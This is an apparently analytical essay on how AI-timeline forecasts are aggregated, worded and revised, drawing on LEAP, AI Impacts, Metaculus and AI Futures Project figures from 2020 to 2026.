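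The evidence for extremizing comes mostly from geopolitical forecasting. In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) used data from the first year of a large forecasting study, in which 1,973 people answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. For 80 questions with two possible outcomes, they divided the forecasters by self-rated expertise and looked for the value of *a* that gave the best Brier score.

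| Forecasters | Combined by | Best a | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

Extremizing improved every group's score, and the less expert forecasters' mean then had the best score. These scores look somewhat better than they should because the researchers chose the parameter *a* using the same questions on which they scored it. But they chose only one number and had 80 questions, so this probably accounts for little of the improvement.

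Baron and colleagues give two reasons why average forecasts are too close to 50%. First, random errors near the ends of the probability scale mostly pull the mean towards the middle, since a forecast that should be 99% has far more room to be too low than too high. Second, people give less extreme probabilities because they know they are missing information. If everyone says 60% for different reasons, someone who knew all those reasons could be much more confident. The second effect remains when the group uses a median, which is why medians improved too.

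In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) took a similar approach, but averaged the logarithms of the odds and then extremized the result. Their method beat several widely used ones on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts.

I would not apply these results directly to AGI dates. The questions that Baron and colleagues used stayed open for an average of 56 days, and the economic forecasts looked only a year or two ahead. Choosing a good value of a also requires many resolved questions, and there will be only one AGI date. The argument for extremizing is weaker here too, because AI forecasters read many of the same benchmark results and papers, so pooling their answers adds less information than it would if each knew something different. Baron and colleagues expect questions to need less extremizing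 when more of the uncertainty is irreducible, meaning that nobody could remove it with information available today. More of the uncertainty is probably irreducible for a date decades away.

Quantile averaging has a more basic problem with distant milestones, because some people think they may never happen. Suppose Eva gave the milestone only a 70% chance of ever happening. She would have no 75% date, so the group would have no average 75% date either. The linear pool and the median can both handle her answer.

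### What the main surveys and platforms do

To show the range of opinion behind LEAP's medians, Murphy and colleagues also fit a smooth curve to each expert's quartiles and combine the curves in a linear pool. The variance of this pooled distribution has two parts:

total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

LEAP's almost even split between uncertainty within forecasters and disagreement between them comes from these parts. For the invented group, the split is 54% uncertainty and 46% disagreement. Averaging the quantiles of curves with the same shape would remove the disagreement.

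Pooling widens the range of LEAP's forecasts for the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. The median expert answer is 18%, and the middle half of the experts' medians runs from 9% to 30%. Once the pool includes each expert's own uncertainty, the middle half runs from about 7% to 35%. Murphy and colleagues warn that the fitted curves rely on guesses about what people believe beyond their quartiles, and that the pool may not be the most accurate forecast.

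Where several probabilities must add up to 100%, LEAP reports means instead of medians, because separate medians need not add up.

AI Impacts, the research group behind the 2023 survey of AI researchers, also fits a curve to each respondent's answers and averages the curves. The choice of rule sometimes makes little difference. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, David Atkinson combined published AGI forecasts using fitted curves and the geometric mean of odds. He got a median of 2043 and described the results as "pretty similar" to those of the method he was replacing.

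Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight than old ones. This keeps its community prediction current on questions that stay open for years, but it also gives more influence to people who return to the site when there is news.

### How the method can create or hide an update

Suppose a striking demonstration leads Ana and Ben to bring their forecasts forward and narrow their ranges. Ana's quartiles are now 2029, 2031 and 2033, and Ben's are 2030, 2032 and 2034. The others don't change their forecasts.

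| Method | Median date before | Median date after |
|---|---|---|
| Median of medians | 2050 | 2050 |
| Average of quantiles | 2052 | 2051 |
| Linear pool | 2044 | 2042 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2042 | 2037 |

A report based on medians would show no reaction to the demonstration, but the linear pool's chance of the milestone by 2035 rises from 26% to 41%. That increase would matter a lot to anyone planning for an early arrival. The geometric mean moves most because Ana and Ben now give earlier dates and are more certain of them.

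A median can also exaggerate an update. If only Chloe had moved her date, from 2050 to 2040, the group's median would have become ten years earlier even though the other four members had not changed their dates. In a panel of hundreds, the dates on either side of the median are usually much closer together, but the median can still jump if many people choose round dates.

Recency weighting can itself make the combined date jump. In one analysis, Baron and colleagues multiplied a forecast's weight by 0.6 for each day without a revision. Suppose all five forecasters last answered three days ago, and Ana and Ben revise today. The other three now have a weight of about 0.22 each, and the weighted median falls from 2050 to 2032. Metaculus uses a different formula, so this example can't show how large its movements are, but a fast-moving community prediction may partly reflect who has answered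 lately.

In LEAP, a small rise in the average hid larger changes in both directions. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute twice asked its panel how AI would rank by 2040 on Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale", where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among people who answered both times, the mean expected level rose by 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. Most participants (74%) stayed within one level of their first answer, but 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

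### When the date depends on the event happening

A different kind of hidden update can occur when a survey asks separately whether AGI will arrive and, if so, when. If p is the chance that it arrives before 2100, and G(t) is the chance that it arrives by date t given that it arrives before 2100, the overall chance by date t is:

F(t) = p × G(t)

LEAP's experts gave the condition an 80% probability, so the unconditional probability F reaches 50% only when the conditional probability G reaches 62.5%. This moves their median from 2050 if the condition holds to about 2057 unconditionally.

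If the experts became more confident that AGI will arrive this century, and p rose to 90% while the three conditional dates stayed the same, the headline would still be 2050. But the unconditional median would move about four years earlier, to 2053. If p were below 50%, there would be no unconditional median before 2100.

Multiplying the medians of separate answers can also give a badly wrong result. For example, three people might give AGI a 90%, 80% and 50% chance of arriving this century and, assuming it does, a 30%, 80% and 50% chance, respectively, of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. But the three people's own probabilities for 2050 are 27%, 64% and 25%, with a median of 27%. Survey organisers can avoid this error by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

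### How much the wording matters

Differences in wording can outweigh any of these effects. The 69-year gap in the 2023 AI Impacts survey came from asking some questions about every task and others about every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so AI that could do every task would seem able to do every occupation. Slow adoption doesn't explain the gap, because the survey asked respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would do. One of LEAP's researchers has called the equivalence of tasks and occupations "reasonably disputed", and people may well think of an occupation as more than a list of tasks. Even so, that alone doesn't seem to justify so large a difference.

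Two questions in a 2022 forecasting tournament produced a smaller gap. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters gave a median of 2060 for "advanced AI". Asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, they gave a 20.5% chance by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. A straight line between those figures puts the median around 2077. Not all of them answered both questions, but the 17-year gap is still larger than most of the differences between methods in the invented example. A change in a group's date is therefore good evidence of a change of mind only when the wording and method stay the same.

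### Asking what a panel will say

The organisers ask about Bostrom because nobody can measure AGI directly and someone has to judge whether it has arrived. LEAP uses its own panel as the judge for some questions, and one of those questions led to a dispute in late 2025.

LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of its panellists would then choose each description as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The first version of the report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, a candidate who is forecast to get 55% of the vote may have an 80% chance of winning.

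titotal (2025), in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, worked through the difference. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects the panel to choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid, and with 20% probability if it is not. Her chance that the panel chooses "rapid" should then be 36%. If she instead expects 86% of panellists to say "rapid" in the first case and 23% in the second, the average share she should predict is about 37% (titotal gives 35%). On these same assumptions, an expert who predicted a 23% share would be giving rapid progress no chance at all. The assumptions are invented, but they show how little the published figure reveals about what experts believe. At least one superforecaster on the panel also said he had misread the question.

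The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario, but it defended the design. Researcher Ezra Karger argued that a forecast of the panel's verdict can be scored, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was. He added that a stubborn expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still give a useful forecast of what his colleagues will say. He also noted that the report's five main findings were based on many other questions.

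Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious and might have pulled answers towards faster progress. In that scenario, household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030, while Metaculus's median date for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032. A LEAP researcher replied that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. That shows how much people disagree about present capabilities, but it does not rule out an anchoring effect. Measuring one would require a second version of the question.

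I think the critics were right about the reporting, and Karger was right that some questions need a judge. As a remedy, titotal proposes asking people directly how likely each scenario is, then asking a separate, scorable question about the panel.

LEAP's AGI question also depends on the panel's verdict, but the problem is milder because experts answer with a probability. An expert who is 80% sure of AGI this century, and thinks the panel has a 10% chance of being wrong whether or not AGI arrives, should answer 74%. The dates may shift too, because panellists could take several years to agree that a system meets the definition. In that case, a forecast that they will agree in 2050 implies an earlier date for AGI itself.

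## What reasons do forecasters give for early and late dates?

LEAP's panellists explain each of their forecasts in writing, so readers can see which news they had in mind. The first three surveys, all from 2025, produced 1.7 million words of explanation. About 1,400 members of the public wrote most of this text. The 339 experts (119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists) wrote about 460,000 words, and 60 superforecasters wrote most of the rest. Experts' explanations averaged 92 words. Superforecasters' explanations were longer, and nearly half exceeded 100 words.

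For each question, Murphy and colleagues compared the explanations behind high forecasts with those behind low ones, grouped them by theme and printed examples. They described how common each argument was in words such as "many" and "a few", so the summaries show which arguments experts use but not whether, for example, energy comes up more often than training data. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about AI risk, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the medians to correct for this, but the quoted explanations can't be corrected in the same way.

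A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the project, doubted that experts are calibrated well enough for their dates to be informative, and urged the organisers to look for the points that disagreements depend on.

Forecasters disagree a lot. The table uses figures from Murphy and colleagues and from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a report on the survey about science and medicine.

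| What experts forecast | Lowest quarter of experts: at most | Median | Highest quarter: at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI helps solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of new US drug sales, 2040 | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| AI's share of US electricity, 2040 | 8% | 12% | 20% |
| Self-driving cars' share of US ride-hailing trips, 2030 | 10% | 20% | 40% |

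Profession accounts for little of this spread. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons between the four groups of experts and found a statistically significant difference in 7.8% of them, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The groups are small, so the comparisons could have missed real differences, but they did not show that economists were the most sceptical or industry staff the most enthusiastic.

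### The speed of AI progress

Panellists who expected rapid progress by 2030 mostly extrapolated from a trend. One wrote that METR's results implied time horizons growing four- to tenfold a year, so AI systems could do weeks or months of work by the late 2020s. The calculation is correct if the trend holds. Others pointed to steady gains from larger models, more data and more computing power, or expected AI to speed up its own development.

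However, METR's trend supports only part of what these panellists were forecasting. LEAP's rapid scenario also included prize-worthy novels and AI that runs companies as well as a highly competent chief executive. It included robots that can do household chores in an unfamiliar home too, and a trend in software tasks is weak evidence about robots.

Panellists who expected slow progress cited a shortage of good training data and the cost of computing power, especially energy. One expected energy to be "the chief bottleneck". Bengio and colleagues' estimates for American electricity supply are less pessimistic. Other panellists who expected slow progress thought even the moderate scenario would need a new kind of AI architecture, and saw no sign of one arriving soon. Nobody can measure how far away an unknown method is, so this objection is harder to check than the one about energy, where forecasters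 can count the power stations under construction.

A panellist can also accept the capability trend and still forecast slow change. One expert argued that a bottleneck does more harm as everything around it speeds up, just as a blocked Suez Canal matters more when world shipping has grown. On this view, the economy may contain thousands of such bottlenecks, and most will stay invisible until AI has sped up the work on either side of them. This applies the reasoning behind Cunningham and colleagues' two-part training process to the whole economy.

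In some of the sharpest disagreements, forecasters didn't dispute any facts. One expert saw nothing in the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release to justify expecting rapid progress over the next five. Another called the last three years "qualitatively immense" and thought highly autonomous systems could follow. Both had seen the same models appear, but in Bayes' rule terms, they disagreed about how likely what they had seen would be if rapid progress were coming.

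The panel also disagreed about company leaders' predictions. Several experts treated them as evidence against fast progress because earlier ones had failed. One called a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would write 90% of code within six months, "a fantastic dud". A missed prediction shows that whoever made it was overconfident, but it is weaker evidence about the technology, which may have improved quickly and still fallen short of an extreme claim.

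### Mathematics

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve. When LEAP first asked about it, in mid-2025, the best model on record solved 19% of them. The median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030.

Forecasters who gave high estimates cited recent gains of about five percentage points every couple of months. They also said that "reasoning" models, which work through many steps before answering, were new and likely to improve quickly. One compared FrontierMath with the older MATH benchmark, where the best score rose from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023 and 90% in 2024.

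Low forecasters often replied that the fastest progress was over and that scores were nearing the flat top of an S-curve. High forecasters also appealed to an S-curve. One expected bigger jumps as scores approached 50%, because a symmetrical S-curve is steepest halfway to its ceiling. If the ceiling is 100%, a score of 19% is still below the steepest part. For the steepest part to have passed already, the ceiling would have to be below 38%. Several low forecasters doubted that language models could ever handle the conceptual side of advanced mathematics, so they might expect a ceiling that low. In that case, their forecast depends on this doubt rather than on the S-curve.

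Murphy and colleagues note that the top score rose from about 1% in June 2024 to 29% in August 2025, or roughly two points a month, and then did not change before their paper came out in November. A three-month pause is compatible with both views.

Forecasters with low estimates said that too few human-written examples exist of the deep, multi-step reasoning these problems require, while those with high estimates expected self-generated data to fill the gap. The panel also disagreed about whether companies would put effort into the benchmark. Some saw mathematics as prestigious and useful for research, but others thought firms would lose interest once better scores were no longer profitable.

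The Millennium Prize problems are much harder. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven of them in 2000, and only one had been solved when LEAP surveyed experts in August and September 2025. The median expert gave AI a 20% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one by the end of 2030, and 60% by the end of 2040.

High forecasters most often cited a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the Millennium problems and might have a result within a year or 18 months. The problem was later identified as Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. High forecasters also cited AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Most low forecasters did not mention Hassabis, or dismissed him as an interested party. One quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June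 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. A mathematician on the panel added that gifted school students can solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career.

Many low forecasters also argued from the base rate of one solution in 25 years, which high forecasters mostly ignored. This rate is weaker support for a low forecast than it sounds. At 0.04 solutions a year, the chance of at least one more within t years is 1 − e^(−0.04t), or about 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. These figures cover solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and a rate based on a single event could easily be several times too high or too low. Compared with the 46%, the median expert's 60% for 2040 implies that AI will make solutions more frequent. A forecaster could give 30% without believing this,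 though if the true base rate is low enough, even 30% could allow for a large contribution from AI.

Forecasters who gave low probabilities also pointed out that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, and that it took more than seven in the only case so far. Many thought this made the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible. If the question depends on the award, they were right about 2027, because a proof would have had to appear within months of the survey. But a proof published by the end of 2028 could still win the prize by the end of 2030.

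Few explanations describe a change of mind. In one that does, a panellist became significantly more optimistic about original mathematics by AI after Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, announced in August 2025 that a version of GPT-5 had improved on a bound in a published paper and that he had checked the proof. By the panellist's own account, evidence of AI capability changed the forecast. This is a single case, and the panellist may have been unusually easy to impress.

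### New drugs and electricity

On drug discovery, low forecasters relied on the known length of the approval process. One put the median time for US approval at over ten years, and noted that no AI-discovered drug seemed to have begun Phase III, the large, late-stage trials. High forecasters answered that AI-discovered drugs had done unusually well in Phase I, which mainly tests safety, and that AI might shorten both drug design and the trials. Several low forecasters had looked at the same trials and said the early candidates' results dropped to ordinary levels in Phase II.

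Developing a drug normally takes about ten years, which limits forecasts for 2027 and 2030 much more than forecasts for 2040. LEAP counted only drugs that depended on AI capabilities developed after 2022, so even a drug begun in 2023 would normally reach patients around 2033. Consistent with this delay, experts expected AI-discovered drugs to earn 1.6% of new drug sales in 2027 and 5% in 2030, and superforecasters broadly agreed. The two groups differed more about 2040, by which time the first of these drugs could have completed development, with experts forecasting 25% and superforecasters 45%.

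A few forecasters with high estimates expected the US government to speed up approvals, while several with low estimates thought political disruption at the regulator would slow them down.

The median expert expected AI to use 7% of the US electricity supply in 2030 and 12% in 2040. Forecasters with higher estimates pointed to the enormous sums that technology companies had committed to data centres, and to competition with China. Those with lower estimates listed what the data centres would need, including permits, chips, cooling water and transmission lines. Some added that AI companies were losing money and might not be able to keep paying for construction.

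Many panellists started from published projections. One cited Boston Consulting Group's estimate that data centres would use 7.5% of US electricity in 2030. That estimate covers all data centres, but LEAP asked only about servers specialised for AI, which the same panellist put at about 28% of the data-centre total. The median forecast of 7% for AI alone therefore implies much faster growth than Boston Consulting Group projected, unless some panellists mistakenly gave a figure for all data centres.

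A low electricity forecast is also poor evidence that someone expects slow AI progress. Some panellists forecast low consumption because they expected chips and software to become more efficient. They mentioned the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models seemed to need less power. Others thought developers would build abroad to avoid American permits and politics. Either change would ease a bottleneck on AI. When Murphy and colleagues compare groups, they nevertheless count a higher electricity forecast as a forecast of faster progress.

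The same thing happened when LEAP asked what share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine would mention AI methods in their abstracts by 2030. A significant proportion of forecasters gave low numbers, which on their own would look like scepticism, because they thought AI would become too ordinary to mention, as computers have.

### Asking about limits directly

LEAP has also asked experts to name the limits themselves. In the first survey they described AI's main cognitive limitations in their own words, and the organisers condensed the answers into seven:

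- inaccuracy, including made-up facts
- shallow reasoning
- lack of long-term memory
- limited ability to generalise
- difficulty monitoring its own thinking and learning continuously
- weakness in robotics
- poor collaboration between systems

A later open question about barriers to the wider use of AI produced a different list: unreliability, regulation, cost, poor data, the difficulty of fitting AI into existing systems, too few uses, low public understanding, and social or cultural unease. Chips and power stations appear on neither list, although experts mention them repeatedly in their explanations of the speed of progress. The earlier question's wording encouraged experts to think about cognitive abilities and the later one's about adoption, so neither list is a ranking of what experts believe holds AI back.

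In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what would enable or block AGI by 2040. Its post on the results gives the panel's AGI dates but doesn't rank those factors.

### Do the reasons produce the numbers?

LEAP collects a forecast and a written explanation for each question, but the explanation may come after the forecast. Readers can't tell from the text whether a panellist reasoned her way to 20% or felt that 20% was about right and then looked for support. The organisers also award prizes for the best explanations, which encourages careful work but may equally reward a persuasive case for a hunch.

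An explanation can include detailed calculations and still leave readers unsure how the panellist reached the forecast. In one explanation about self-driving cars, the panellist started with Waymo's 1,500 robotaxis and multiplied the fleet by about 2.3 each year. This gave 104,000 cars and 18% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030. The panellist said the calculation assumed 13.6 rides per car per day, but the stated total of 2.5 million daily rides works out at 24. With 13.6, the share would be about 10%. One of the figures is probably a mistake, and the panellist also adjusted the result for competition from Tesla.

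Most explanations don't include a calculation. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses a separate survey in which the median forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, was 20 percentage points too low. Of the few dozen respondents who gave reasons, many expected the benchmark to be hard, but the review found it unclear how they got from that belief to a particular score. Many others thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a cybersecurity test, a reason that concerns what companies disclose rather than what their models can do.

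Forecasters also choose which evidence to discuss. On the Millennium problems, high forecasters wrote about DeepMind and left out the base rate, while low forecasters tended to do the reverse. The evidence they cited may not be what moved them, since panellists who already thought AI was close to original mathematics had more reason to find Hassabis credible than those who thought it was far off. The low forecasters may have known about his remark and judged that he would have been equally likely to make it whether or not a solution was near, in which case leaving it out was reasonable. LEAP also shows everyone the same background information and past data, which Murphy and colleagues acknowledge makes the forecasts less independent, and some reasons probably recur because they appeared in that material.

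In an earlier tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, experts and superforecasters could exchange reasons for their forecasts, but Murphy and colleagues report that debate generally failed to resolve their disagreements. If the stated reasons explained most of their disagreement, exchanging them should have brought the forecasts closer together. The participants may simply have heard the arguments before, but much of the disagreement may also have come from beliefs they never wrote down.

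## What happened to the forecasts as AI advanced from 2020 to 2026?

Debate seldom changed forecasters' minds, but most groups that published dates for advanced AI revised them between 2020 and 2026. The largest revisions, between 2022 and 2023, moved dates a decade or more earlier. Many forecasters then moved their dates somewhat later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

Metaculus has the most continuous record, with questions on two milestones. "Weakly general AI" is a single system that can do several things a typical college graduate finds easy, including exploring all 24 rooms of the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and doing the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. "General AI" has to assemble a car from instructions, show expertise in many fields and pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose the machine. Manifold's *When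 will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a play-money betting site, states that participants in that test can send images and audio as well as text.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI, median | General AI, median |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | not yet asked |
| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
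| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| About October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The figures up to 2023 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and the later ones from Metaculus. In the year to spring 2023, Metaculus's forecast date for general AI moved about 26 years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and The Decoder names progress in language models as the probable cause. The timing fits, and ChatGPT was unusually persuasive evidence of AI's capabilities because anyone could try it. But two forecasts a year apart aren't enough to separate its effect from that of the image generators and language models released earlier in 2022.

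After that, the date for general AI moved much less. It stood at April 2030 at some point before March 2025, according to an early reading of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), and the latest date in the table is June 2033. The forecast wait still shrank, from eight and a half years in spring 2023, when the date was October 2031, to four years in October 2026, when it was November 2030.

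The median also doesn't reflect the largest change of 2026, which was in the upper quartile. In October 2025 the Metaculus community gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving after June 2045, if at all. About a year later, the date for that same 25% chance was October 2036. The upper quartile had moved almost nine years earlier, compared with two and a half years for the median and seven months for the lower quartile. Most of the revision therefore came from the community considering very late dates less likely.

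### Why the easier milestone slipped

The date for weakly general AI moved from January 2026 to August 2028 over three years in which benchmark scores kept rising. Much of this slip requires no bad news. In August 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a 25% chance by January 2026, 50% by April 2027 and 75% by June 2030. Suppose January 2026 arrives and no system has qualified. A forecaster who has learned nothing else should remove the first 25% and find the middle of what is left:

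0.25 + 0.75 / 2 = 0.625

Her new median is the date by which she used to give a 62.5% chance. That date lies between April 2027 and June 2030, in the second half of 2028. Removing the dates that had passed should therefore have delayed her median by more than a year on its own. Repeating the calculation for late July 2026 gives a median in the spring or summer of 2029. The community's actual median that month was August 2028, so other news over the year may, on balance, have favored an earlier date. Alternatively, many forecasters may not have returned to the site to remove the dates that had passed.

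Another common explanation is the resolution criteria. A single system has to pass every test, including one on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so a higher score on a mathematics benchmark is not enough. One trader cited the single-system requirement and the game as the reason for betting 500 units of play money on No in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a Manifold market that opened when Metaculus's date was October 2025. AI companies also have little commercial reason to run such a test, so a system could be able to pass long before anyone announces that it has.

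The criteria help explain why rising scores did not bring the date forward, but not why it moved later. The Decoder described the same requirements in spring 2023, when the community expected a system to meet them by January 2026. For the criteria to explain the delay, forecasters would have had to learn something new about them after that, such as that developers were ignoring the game.

The community also became more cautious about general AI in autumn 2025, although that question has different tests. Between early August and late October, its median forecast moved 11 months later. The passing of three months without a general AI system can't account for this, because Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had shown only a 25% chance of one before late November 2027, and very little of that chance fell within those three months. Disappointment with GPT-5, which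 OpenAI released in August, may have contributed, but this is a guess.

The slip had largely reversed by the time of a later Metaculus reading, apparently from late October 2026, which gave a median forecast of September 2027 for weakly general AI. If the reading does date from late October, forecasters collectively put a 25% probability on dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some may believe that an existing system would pass if someone ran the tests. Others probably haven't updated their forecasts, which makes the median earlier than it would be in a new poll.

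### What AI researchers expected

Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The surveys' main milestone is high-level machine intelligence, which the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition excludes tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Each entry below gives the date by which the combined forecast puts the chance of reaching this milestone at 50%, with the wait from the survey in brackets.

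| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 (45 years) | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 (37 years) | 2164 (142 years) |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 (24 years) | 2116 (93 years) |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 (18 years) | 2098 (74 years) |

The numbers of respondents come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the latest dates come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. A later AI Impacts paper gives 2060 for the 2022 survey. On that figure, the forecast date moved one year in the six years before 2022 and 13 years in the year after, according to a passage from the paper that Zvi quotes in *AI Impacts Survey*.

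Researchers' forecast date did not change between 2016 and 2022, although AI advanced during those years. OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, for example, and researchers were better placed than most people to see what it could do. The unchanged date suggests that they had expected roughly this much progress. ChatGPT came out a few months after the 2022 survey, and their date then moved a lot. This is surprising because researchers already knew how language models worked.

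Sarma and colleagues point out that between 2022 and 2023 the forecast for every task moved 13 years earlier, while the forecast for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Yet each wait shrank by about 35%, and by a further 25% and 20% respectively in the 2024 survey. Respondents may have concluded that everything would happen about a third sooner, without reconsidering what either milestone requires. A uniform reduction is easier to explain as a response to the general pace of progress than to the removal of a particular obstacle.

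The December 2024 figures, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, can't show how researchers reacted to the events of 2025 and 2026. Portfolio reports that the organisers sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, and that 1,580 remained after they removed people invited by mistake. The survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it samples from. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that critics underestimate how robust the method is, partly because earlier write-ups described it too briefly.

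### The same people, nine months apart

LEAP, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveys the same people repeatedly, unlike AI Impacts. The same 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale in both summer 2025 and spring 2026.

| Group | Mean level, summer 2025 | Mean level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
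| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters revised their forecasts about twice as much as experts did and ended almost exactly where the experts had begun. The gap between the two groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17. Superforecasters' most common first choice rose from level 7 to level 8 (comparable to electricity). The share of experts who considered level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. In spring 2026 the average expert gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 (comparable to agriculture) and 11% to level 10 (comparable to the rise of humans).

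These changes are modest given how quickly AI systems improved over the nine months, and 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. If the published percentages cover all 264 people, about 40 moved up by more than one level and 29 moved down by more than one. If moves up and down were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur nearly a quarter of the time, so the large changes alone are weak evidence of a real shift, and the case for one depends on the many smaller changes.

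The LEAP comparison doesn't show whether the panel's AGI dates changed, because the Forecasting Research Institute compares only the impact forecasts from the two surveys. In the spring survey, the median forecast for when a model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

The experts' forecast that the longest 80% horizon would reach eight hours in 2030 is hard to reconcile with their forecast that it would grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. That is a doubling about every seven months, and at this pace the horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. Either the experts expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or they answered the two questions without comparing them. Superforecasters gave almost the same figure for the end of 2026 but expected the eight-hour horizon two years earlier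 than the experts did, which fits the trend better.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

Individual forecasters who publish their reasons reveal more about why their dates changed. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland belong to the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Both moved their dates later over the rest of that year, then earlier again in early 2026.

In 2023 and 2024, most prominent forecasters who repeatedly published AGI forecasts moved them earlier, although Tamay Besiroglu was an exception. In 2025, Anthropic head Dario Amodei, forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd in this group moved his earlier. Everyone in the group who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. These forecasters use somewhat different definitions of AGI and follow one another's work, so their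 agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent revisions would be.

The AI Futures Project's main early milestone is now an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In December 2025 the project released a new model, which gave May 2031 as its representative date for this milestone and July 2034 for superintelligence. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る*, a short article on a Japanese technology site, 一色 (2026) describes these dates as about four years later than the old model's and attributes the delay to shortages of power and chips and to slow data-centre construction, which the new model represents in detail.

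The revision in that account is better classed as a change of model than as a response to evidence about bottlenecks. Concern about chips and electricity predated December 2025. If the old model left these limits out, adding them corrected an omission and did not require evidence that they had worsened. Another reason for the revision concerns capability. The project lowered its estimate of how much AI had been speeding up software research at the time *AI 2027* came out, because the systems of early 2025 had been less useful than it thought.

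The model's four-year delay also overstates how far its builders changed their minds. The old model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a similar but slightly harder milestone, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he had not yet found.

In April 2026 the project's quarterly update put the doubling time of METR's time horizon, a measure of demonstrated capability, at 4 to 4.5 months, down from the older figure of seven.

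By summer 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead had become less willing to rely on time horizons. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, and forecasters disagree strongly about whether the trend will steepen. The project therefore added two other ways of estimating the date, one based on the revenue of the leading AI company and the other on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If u is today's uplift, U is the uplift of an automated coder and D is the time in which u − 1 doubles, the remaining wait is:

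T = D × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

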